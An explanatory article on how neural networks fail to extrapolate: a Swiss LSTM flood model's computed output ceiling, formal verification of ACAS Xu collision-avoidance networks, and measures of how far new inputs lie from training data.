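Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, fed artificial storms to models of real Swiss rivers to see whether an LSTM can predict floods larger than those it was trained on. In this range sweep, they raised the rain in steps, past the largest daily amount in the training data, and kept the rest of the weather as recorded. Li and colleagues ran a similar test, the HydroTuring probe, on Google's LSTM, and only 7 per cent of the added rain became runoff. Baste and colleagues also calculated the highest flow their network could predict in any weather, and examined its internal values to find out why the predictions stopped rising.

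### The models and the storms

Baste and colleagues trained the LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments, using data from October 1995 to September 2005. Its daily inputs are precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, sunshine and water stored as snow, and it also receives 22 fixed attributes of each catchment. They trained five networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions.

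They compared the LSTM with a hybrid model, in which another LSTM sets the parameters of 16 versions of HBV each day. HBV's equations then calculate the flow and conserve water, so the hybrid model can't simply lose the extra rain.

In the test years, from October 2010 to September 2015, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.84 and the hybrid model 0.79. An ordinary HBV model, calibrated to each catchment separately, reached 0.64.

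The artificial storms came from MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, which estimates the size of very rare storms at more than 300 weather stations. A storm at least as large as one with a 100-year return period occurs once in 100 years on average, so the chance in any one year is about 1 per cent. Engineers use such estimates to plan infrastructure.

Baste and colleagues chose 25 catchments with a weather station inside them or at most 2.5 kilometres away. In the test years of these catchments, they found 201 days of very heavy rain, ranging from 34 to 139 millimetres. They replaced this rain with artificial storms that had return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years and lasted one, three or five days, dividing the rain in the longer storms evenly between the days. The wettest day in the training data had 234 millimetres of precipitation, and one of the artificial one-day storms had 304.

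### How an LSTM calculates a flow

Each network in this experiment is an LSTM with 64 memory cells, which it updates every day. In the formulas below, x is the day's inputs, and h′ and c′ are the previous day's hidden values and memory. The W, U and b terms are weights and biases fixed by training. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, while tanh rises from −1 to 1.

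| Quantity | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i = σ(W_i x + U_i h′ + b_i) | 0 to 1 |
| Forget gate | f = σ(W_f x + U_f h′ + b_f) | 0 to 1 |
| New content | g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h′ + b_g) | −1 to 1 |
| Output gate | o = σ(W_o x + U_o h′ + b_o) | 0 to 1 |
| Memory | c = f·c′ + i·g | Can build up over several days |
| Hidden value | h = o·tanh(c) | −1 to 1 |

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains, and the input gate sets how much new content the cell adds to it. The output gate then scales the result. Finally, the network multiplies each hidden value by an output weight w and adds up the products and a bias b:

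predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

### The highest flow the network can predict

In their 2024 paper on training with many basins, Kratzert and colleagues derived a limit from this last formula. Because every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, a cell with output weight w can add at most |w| to the prediction. The predicted flow therefore can't exceed the bias plus the sum of the absolute output weights:

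upper limit = b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|

Suppose a network has three cells with output weights 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and a bias of 0.1. The limit on its output is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.6. The negative weight adds 0.5 because its hidden value could be −1. Modellers usually standardise the flows before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so they must convert the limit back. If the mean flow is 2 millimetres a day and the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 2 + 2.6 × 5 = 15 millimetres a day. More rain cannot raise the prediction above this limit, because rain affects the output only through the hidden values.

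For the Swiss LSTM, Baste and colleagues calculated an average limit of 73 millimetres a day. The largest flow in the training data was 183 millimetres, during a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. The network therefore cannot reproduce some of the floods it was trained on. However, only 66 daily flows in the training data, about 0.01 per cent of the total, exceed 73 millimetres.

The formula allows a higher limit. Training could have produced output weights large enough for any flood, and a more varied training set tends to produce larger ones. Kratzert and colleagues compared one LSTM trained on 531 American basins with 531 LSTMs trained on one basin each. Over ten test years, only 10 observed daily flows exceeded the limit of the shared network, while more than 6,000 exceeded the limits of the single-basin networks. This is another reason to train on many basins, even for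 someone who only wants predictions for one.

Baste and colleagues aren't certain why their network's limit is below the highest flows in its training data. Very large floods may depend on different processes, such as water running over the surface instead of through the soil, and a network that adapted to them might predict ordinary days less well. They also mention noise in the data and the use of squared errors in training as possible causes. Gupta and colleagues showed that maximising NSE, a score based on squared errors, favours predictions that vary too little.

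### Raising the rain

The highest flow the LSTM predicted in the sweep was 60 millimetres a day, for the 304-millimetre storm in the Magliaso-Ponte catchment in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for three days and for five days, and the prediction still didn't exceed 60. Five such days would bring more rain than the wettest year on record anywhere in Switzerland, which had 4,173 millimetres.

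The results for less extreme storms may matter more to engineers. The next table shows how much the rain and the predicted peak flow increased from the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm.

| Storms | Rain | LSTM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest predicted flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the highest predicted flow in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

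As an example of the first row, suppose the 50-year storm brings 200 millimetres of rain and both models predict a peak flow of 50 millimetres a day, or 25 per cent of the rain. The 300-year storm then brings 278 millimetres. The LSTM predicts a peak flow of 53 millimetres a day (19 per cent of the rain), and the hybrid model predicts 75.5 (27 per cent). Hydrologists generally expect this percentage to rise or at least stay the same in larger storms, because more of the catchment becomes too wet to absorb rain.

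The storms in both rows were especially likely to bring the LSTM close to its limit, so the rows overstate the problem for an average storm. In catchments where little of the rain reaches the river, the LSTM often predicted more flow than the hybrid model, and its response flattened less. The two models also differed less when the rain was spread over three days, and still less when it was spread over five.

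### A computed bound and the largest output found

Unlike the 60 millimetres, the 73 millimetres is a mathematical bound, which holds for every possible input but may be impossible to reach. To reach it, every hidden value with a positive output weight would have to be close to 1 on the same day that every hidden value with a negative weight was close to −1. If heavy rain instead pushes all three hidden values in the small example towards 1, the output approaches 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.6, which is 10 millimetres a day, below that example's bound of 15.

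The network's true maximum is at least 60 millimetres, because the network produced that value in the sweep. Baste and colleagues call this value the "design limit", but the sweep covered only the inputs that someone tried, and a different combination of temperature, snow and earlier rain might lead to a higher prediction. The true maximum lies between 60 and 73 millimetres. For some networks, solvers can calculate tighter bounds than the simple sum that gives the 73 millimetres.

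The bound is easy to calculate because it requires only the output weights, the bias and the scaling of the flows. Someone planning for a flood of 100 millimetres a day could reject this LSTM without running it. A bound above 100 would be much less informative, because the network might never come near that value.

### Why the signal gets lost

The obvious explanation for the flat response is that the memory cells saturate. As c grows, tanh(c) approaches 1, so further rain hardly changes the hidden value. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the absolute value of tanh(c) was at least 0.9, meaning c was at least 1.47 or at most −1.47. With the rain recorded on the selected days, between 19 and 58 per cent of the cells were already saturated on average.

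Memory saturation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, more rain should saturate more cells until almost none could respond, but the counts that Baste and colleagues give for three catchments don't follow this pattern. Each number in the table is the highest count of saturated cells among the five networks, out of 64.

| Storm | Andermatt | Pollegio-Campagna | Magliaso-Ponte |
|---|---|---|---|
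| One day, 50-year | 37 | 32 | 48 |
| One day, 300-year | 34 | 32 | 48 |
| Three days, 50-year | 45 | 51 | 50 |
| Three days, 300-year | 45 | 50 | 51 |

For one-day storms, the number of saturated cells stayed the same or fell slightly as the rain increased. Even 1,000 millimetres in a day didn't saturate all the cells. In two of the catchments, three-day storms saturated many more cells than one-day storms.

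Duration matters partly because the formulas limit how much new content can change a cell's memory in a day. The product i·g is always between −1 and 1, so that change is less than 1, however hard it rains. A cell that starts the day at zero ends it with tanh(c) below 0.76, so it needs at least two days to become saturated.

The gates can also keep the rain out of the memory. When Baste and colleagues examined them, they found that in most one-day storms the input gate blocked the new rain or the forget gate erased most of the earlier memory. An input gate can close in heavy rain if its weight on rain is negative. Suppose that i = σ(1 − 0.5r), where r is the day's rain in standardised units, and that the old memory is 0.5, the forget gate 0.9 and the new content close to 1 in both of these cases:

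| Rain r | Input gate i | New memory c | tanh(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 + 0.62 = 1.07 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47 | 0.44 |

The cell isn't saturated in either case, but it retains less of the larger storm than of the smaller one. During training, such a weight may be harmless because ordinary rain leaves the gate partly open. The numbers here are invented, and Baste and colleagues published counts only for the memory cells, not for the gates. Their explanation fits those counts, because a closed input gate would keep heavier rain from saturating more cells.

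### Larger networks and more data

Baste and colleagues also trained networks with 256 cells instead of 64, and added the 531 American catchments to the training data. Baste and colleagues report these results, in millimetres a day:

| Cells | Training data | Computed limit | Highest prediction in the sweep | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 76 | 183 |
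| 64 | Switzerland and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Both changes helped, but the computed limit rose more than the predictions did. With a limit of 193 millimetres, the last network could in principle predict the 183-millimetre Chli Schliere flood, but none of its predictions in the sweep exceeded 110 millimetres. The larger networks' predictions also still flattened as the rain increased. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the American data, because the networks trained on both countries received only three daily weather inputs and 12 catchment descriptions.

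Changing the training objective had less effect. Baste and colleagues added a fifth of the largest squared error to the usual average, so badly missed floods counted for more. This raised the computed limit to about 101 millimetres, but the prediction for the 300-year storm in Magliaso-Ponte rose only from 60 to 63. Ordinary predictions became worse, with the median NSE falling from 0.84 to 0.75.

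They then tried to remove the saturating functions. Training became unstable when they replaced the tanh in the formula for the hidden value with softplus, a smooth function that keeps rising. A newer design called sLSTM uses exponential functions for the input and forget gates, so the gates can exceed 1. But it divides the memory by a running total of the gate values to keep the numbers manageable. This makes the memory a weighted average of new contents that each lie between −1 and 1, so the hidden values still have the same limits. The sLSTM predicted only 52 millimetres for the same storm.

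Other types of network, such as transformers, which process a whole sequence at once, may have similar problems. Baste and colleagues (2025) mention in a reply to a referee (*Reply to RC1*) that a transformer had also failed to predict flows above the range of its training data in their experiments so far.

### Would real storms give the same result?

The sweep changed only the rain. A real storm of 300 millimetres would come with its own temperature and sunshine, so the network may have reacted partly to the mismatch between the rain and the other inputs. Baste and colleagues, including Klotz, who raised this objection to the Great Lakes study, acknowledge that the experiment breaks the links between the inputs. They tried to limit the problem by replacing rain only on days that were already very wet.

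Basil Kraft, one of the journal's two referees, suggested looking for the same saturation in the extreme storms in the test data, to rule out the altered inputs as the cause. Baste and colleagues did so and found less saturation than in the artificial storms. But the real storms were also smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether the altered inputs caused the saturation.

The computed limit depends only on the trained weights, so even realistic weather couldn't make the LSTM predict more than 73 millimetres. But unrealistic combinations of inputs could explain part of the gap between 60 and 73 millimetres, and part of the weak response to the less extreme storms.

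The size of the storms is also uncertain. MeteoSwiss estimates rain at a single point, while the models were trained on averages over whole catchments. The heaviest rain in a storm usually falls on a small area, so a storm that drops one station's 300-year rainfall on an entire catchment is probably rarer than once in 300 years. This matters little for finding the LSTM's limit, but the predicted flows shouldn't be read as estimates of 300-year floods.

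### The hybrid model's straight line

The hybrid model's predictions kept rising with the rain because of the design of HBV, whose stores release water in proportion to their contents. The LSTM inside the hybrid model also saturates in extreme storms, so the parameters hardly change and the flow rises almost in a straight line. As with the hybrid models that Reichert and colleagues discussed, this response is built into the equations, so it is not evidence that real rivers respond in the same way.

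According to hydrological theory, the curve should steepen as the ground fills with water, so the hybrid model may underestimate the largest floods too. Its highest prediction was 144 millimetres a day, also below the highest flow in training. Baste and colleagues accept that the response could flatten in some real catchments, and they don't claim that the hybrid model is right about any particular river. The sweep is therefore strong evidence that the LSTM can't represent very large floods, but much weaker evidence of how large those floods would be.

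The journal published the referees' comments with the preprint, *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025). The anonymous second referee agreed that peak flow should keep rising with extreme rain but wanted a clearer hydrological explanation. The referee also objected that the main figures showed only a few floods, and that Baste and colleagues had taken the models' settings from earlier studies instead of tuning them. Better settings might have raised the limit of 73 millimetres, as the results with 256 cells suggest, but any LSTM with this kind of output layer has some limit.

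### What the accuracy scores missed

The same referee thought NSE was too narrow a measure for a paper about extremes. The final version adds several measures of peak flow, but these don't reveal the problem either. In the test years, the hybrid model generally had larger errors at flood peaks than the LSTM. With the recorded rain for the 201 selected days, the LSTM's RMSE was 1.08 millimetres a day, compared with 1.22 for the hybrid model. Someone comparing the models on real weather would have preferred the LSTM, even for floods.

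As those scores indicate, the LSTM predicts most floods in the record better, and it may be the better choice for everyday forecasting. But the median NSE of 0.84 did not show that the network's predictions had a ceiling at less than half of the largest flow in its training data, or that its response to rain flattened well before that ceiling. The test data contained too few floods of that size for the ceiling to affect the median.

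Larger collections of observed floods do show a difference between hybrid models and LSTMs. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for hourly flows in American basins from 2009 to 2018. Their median NSEs were similar, 0.710 for the hybrid model and 0.726 for the LSTM. But for floods with return periods above 100 years, the LSTM's predicted peaks were wrong by 59.4 per cent, and the hybrid model's error was about a third smaller. The models used different weather datasets, which may account for some of the difference. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) left extreme floods out of training and found only a slight advantage for a hybrid model.

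Yang and colleagues also show that flood predictions can improve with little change in NSE. When they added equations to their hybrid model for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it, the median NSE rose only from 0.706 to 0.710. But errors in peak flow fell for floods of every return period they examined, and fell most for sharp floods in small, dry basins.

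## Proving what a network does across a whole range of inputs

A range sweep shows a network's output only for the inputs tested. Baste and colleagues instead calculated the Swiss flood model's ceiling from the network's weights, and that ceiling holds for any weather. Formal verification extends this approach to other statements about a network, proving or disproving them for every input within a chosen range. A set of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions has been a standard test case since 2017.

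### Gaps between the samples

A fine sweep of one input takes little computation, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, ten values for each make 100,000 combinations, and a hundred values for each make 10 billion. At a million calculations per second, the larger grid takes almost three hours. A thousand values for each input would take about 32 years.

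Even a fine grid leaves gaps. Consider this function of a single input:

s(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 1.02) − 2000·ReLU(x − 1.03) + 1000·ReLU(x − 1.04)

A network's output could be zero everywhere except for inputs between 1.02 and 1.04, where it rises to 10 and falls back. A sweep of the inputs in steps of 0.1 would show a flat line. Training may seldom produce such a narrow spike, but the sweep can't rule one out.

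Historical records leave larger gaps than a planned grid. The 14,610 daily records in the estimate by Li and colleagues can cover at most 1.5 per cent of a million input regimes. The true share is smaller because many days are similar.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these prototype networks behave as intended.

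Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading relative to the drone's own course, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

The network calculates a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One is "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The others are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second. Each network contains 300 ReLUs in six layers.

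Developers tested earlier collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Spread evenly over the five inputs of just one network, that many encounters would cover about 17 values of each input. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient to prove that a network has no faults.

### Interval bounds

A verifier can bound a network's output by calculating with whole ranges instead of single numbers. Take this small network, for x between 0 and 2:

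y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first term lies between 0 and 2. In the second, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives the difference a range of [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The true range is [0, 1], because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Interval arithmetic overestimates it by treating the two terms as independent. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

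The bound is still valid, since y never leaves [−1, 2]. It proves that y stays below 3, but not that y stays below 1.5, which is also true. In a deep network, each layer starts from the overestimated ranges of the layer before it, so the final range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

Dividing the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bound. For x between 1 and 1.5, interval arithmetic gives [0.5, 1.5], and for a piece of width 0.01 it gives [0.99, 1.01]. This takes many pieces, and their number grows with the number of inputs just as the number of points in a grid does, but the pieces leave no gaps between them.

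### Linear relaxation and splitting

Linear relaxation keeps track of how both terms depend on x. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never below 0 or below x − 1, and never above x/2. The other term is simply x, because x isn't negative here. Therefore:

- y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0.
- y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

This gives the exact range, [0, 1]. The choice of line matters, because using 0 instead of x − 1 as the lower limit would show only that y is at most x, and therefore at most 2. Some modern verifiers adjust the slopes of these lines to get the tightest bound.

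Linear relaxation isn't always exact. If the first bend moves from 0 to 0.5, the network becomes y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 1). Its true range is [0, 0.5], but linear relaxation gives [−0.25, 0.75].

Splitting the input range at x = 1 removes the remaining error. Below x = 1, the second ReLU is inactive and returns zero, so only the first needs a relaxation, which bounds y within [0, 0.5]. Above x = 1, both ReLUs are active, so y = (x − 0.5) − (x − 1) = 0.5 exactly.

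| Method | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Relaxation after splitting at x = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

Verifiers often combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a bound, split the problem only where the bound is too loose, and repeat.

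### Why exact answers can take so long

When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function and verifying it is easy. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier must avoid checking most of them.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether at least one input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. Running the network is enough to check a proposed input, but no known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

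Their proof turns a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three values in a clause, ReLUs can calculate

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one value is true and 0 if none is. With 20 clauses, it adds up the 20 results, and the sum can reach 20 only if one assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. Extra ReLUs force the inputs to stay very close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

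This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may be temporarily inconsistent. The program fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only if it is still inconsistent after five repairs. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

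### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each with a minimum and maximum for every input and a requirement for the output. Property 5, for example, covers an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, about 11 to 23 degrees to the left, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The drone's speed is between 100 and 400 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 400. For every combination of these values, the network must choose a strong right turn.

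Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" scores at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear" never has the worst score | Held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
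| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear" | Held on 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone | Not "clear" | Held on 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | Failed |
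| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away, different network from property 6 | "Clear" | Held |

Property 8 failed because of a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Sampling inputs in simulation had already revealed the same discrepancy, but only a proof could show that the networks that passed had no such inputs anywhere in the box.

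Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to run a stronger version of a perturbation test. Around one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any of the five values could alter the advice, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

These proofs were slow. Property 6 took about 50 hours to check for one network, and property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network, counting only the networks where the check reached an answer.

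### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification has since become much faster. Researchers compare their programs in an annual competition, whose 2026 results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds per network for property 1. It also found a violation of property 7, for which Reluplex had found no answer, in 0.37 seconds.

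The next table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved for several kinds of network, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid networks with sines and cosines | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
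| Residual network for classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a convolutional image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. The problems also differ, in that the transformer test excluded the easy cases, while some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel. In another test, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems on networks trained to make robustness provable. That test deliberately included many of the hardest cases.

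For extrapolation, the range of inputs a proof covers matters more than the size of the network. The transformer problems allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its full range, so the proofs cover only images almost identical to known photographs. Proofs across a whole operating range are mostly limited to networks with few inputs. In one test, the range covers every state of a simulated control system with two to six inputs, and three programs solved all 12 problems.

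An LSTM river model that reads a year of weather has well over a thousand inputs. Several competing verifiers support recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, but none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is an LSTM. The competition therefore gives little indication of how well a verifier would work on a river model across its whole range of weather inputs.

In principle, a verifier can also turn a metamorphic test into a proof. It would check that warming reduces the flow for every pair of inputs in the box that differ by one degree, rather than for a few records. The competition's new problem format allows such comparisons between two runs of a network. Four programs found violations in all 50 new problems that required ACAS Xu outputs to change in only one direction.

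### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the same network can still return slightly different outputs when the precision or the order of operations changes.

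These differences can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched near the boundary between two answers and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Current programs find that property 2 fails on 34 of the 36 networks, not 35. Rounding may explain the difference, but the cause is unclear.

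Rounding errors are harmless for many purposes. A proof that a river model never predicts more than 73 millimetres a day is just as useful if the true limit is 73.0001. Rounding matters more when a network chooses between two pieces of advice with nearly equal scores. One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter property, such as that the scores always differ by more than any possible rounding error.

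Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such error. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other, but the organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

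A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because anyone can run the network on it. Researchers are developing verifiers that write out their proofs for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### The property, the box and the world

A proof holds for every input in the box, provided the verifier and its arithmetic are correct. Because the calculation uses only the weights, the box can extend far beyond the training data. But someone still has to choose the right property, which can be difficult. Property 2, for example, failed on 35 networks, and the developers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may continue to advise one even when the intruder is far away.

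Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their checks of properties 3 and 4. These networks handle cases where the previous advice was "clear" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. The competition includes them, and both properties fail on all three. "Clear" may be reasonable advice with a minute or more to spare, so these failures don't necessarily indicate a fault.

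The box may also leave out inputs that occur later. The proof of property 1 covers only intruders flying at up to 60 feet per second. A larger box, however, may include impossible inputs. For a river model, a box with temperatures from −15 to 38 °C on every day of the year would include weather that jumps between these extremes overnight. The verifier might then find a counterexample that would never occur on a real river, which is a more extreme form of Klotz's objection to the Great Lakes test. Excluding impossible weather requires a description of which combinations are possible, and that is uncertain in a warmer climate.

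A proof also does not show that the network's output is accurate. For example, a verifier could correctly prove that the output of the two-unit network fitted to y = x² rises everywhere between 0 and 10, even though the network predicts 28 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

ACAS Xu's advice is meant to keep two aircraft apart, but the ten properties concern only single outputs. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, which become the inputs for the next piece of advice. Manzanas Lopez (2022) describes a separate competition for verifying such loops between a network and the system it controls. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the loop for the collision-avoidance networks and found that following their advice could be unsafe, even though most of the ten properties had held.

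## Measuring how far a new input lies from the training data

Ecologists often train a model on samples from a limited number of places and then use it to map a whole continent, parts of which may have climates unlike any in the samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed masking those parts and called the rest of the map the model's "area of applicability". The mask requires a measure of how much a new input differs from the training data, and several simpler measures miss important cases.

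### Range flags and Mahalanobis distance

A range flag marks any value below the training minimum or above the training maximum. Suppose temperature and sunlight are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both range from −3 to 3 in the training data. Their correlation is 0.9, slightly stronger than in the Great Lakes study. The point (2, 2) is a warm, sunny day and (2, −2) is a warm, dark one. The range flag marks neither day, although the second should almost never occur.

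The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. It measures how far a point lies from the mean, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. For two standardised inputs x and y with correlation ρ, it is

D = √( (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²) )

For (2, 2) this gives √(0.8 / 0.19) ≈ 2.1, and for (2, −2) √(15.2 / 0.19) ≈ 8.9. Both points are 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but the data have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the line where both inputs rise together and only 0.32 at right angles to it. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, about 12 per cent of days lie further out than the first point and practically none further out than the second.

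The Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single ellipse. If all the samples come from hot lowlands and cold mountains, the mean temperature lies in between, where there are no samples. But the Mahalanobis distance at that temperature is zero.

Researchers also apply the formula to a network's internal values instead of its inputs, but this can fail in other ways. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) compared familiar images of skin lesions with images from another dataset. In all 13 versions of the network, the median distance was smaller for the unfamiliar dataset. In one group of versions, the median squared distance was 8.57 for the unfamiliar images and 13.50 for the familiar ones, so a warning based on distance would have tended to flag the wrong images.

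### The convex hull with many inputs

A point lies inside the convex hull of the training data if it is a weighted average of training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to check this with linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities. This test can exclude (2, −2) without assuming that the data form an ellipse, but the hull still includes the empty gap between the lowlands and the mountains.

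When a network has many inputs, almost every new point lies outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) / d training points. For 100 inputs, that is about 10 trillion points, far more than any weather record contains.

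Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In a disc, 81 per cent of the area lies within nine-tenths of the radius, but in 100 dimensions the share is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Nearly every new point is therefore close to the surface, where training points are unlikely to surround it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that prediction with high-dimensional data requires leaving the convex hull of the training data even if the distribution stays the same.

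Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images, using 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 internal values that a trained network calculates for each image.

| Images | 10 values | 20 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
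| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify many such test images correctly, so a system that rejected every input outside the hull would discard many correct predictions. An input's distance from the hull may be more useful. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the hull, but only by a limited amount.

### Data near a curved surface

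One reply to this argument is the manifold hypothesis, which is the idea that natural data with many inputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, for example, but most combinations of them look like noise. If the surface is curved, interpolation would have to follow the curve, as *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) points out.

Suppose the training data consist of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie on a circle around the origin, and a new point, (0.71, 0.71), lies halfway along the arc between them. The convex hull of the training points is the straight line segment joining them, so the new point is outside it. But all three points can be described by their angle alone, and by that measure the new point is within the training range, since 45° lies between 0° and 90°.

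Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for a low-dimensional surface in networks that classify digits and small photographs. He trained a second network to compress the 128 values in the last hidden layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct the original values. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. With up to eight numbers, almost all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, but with 16, about half did.

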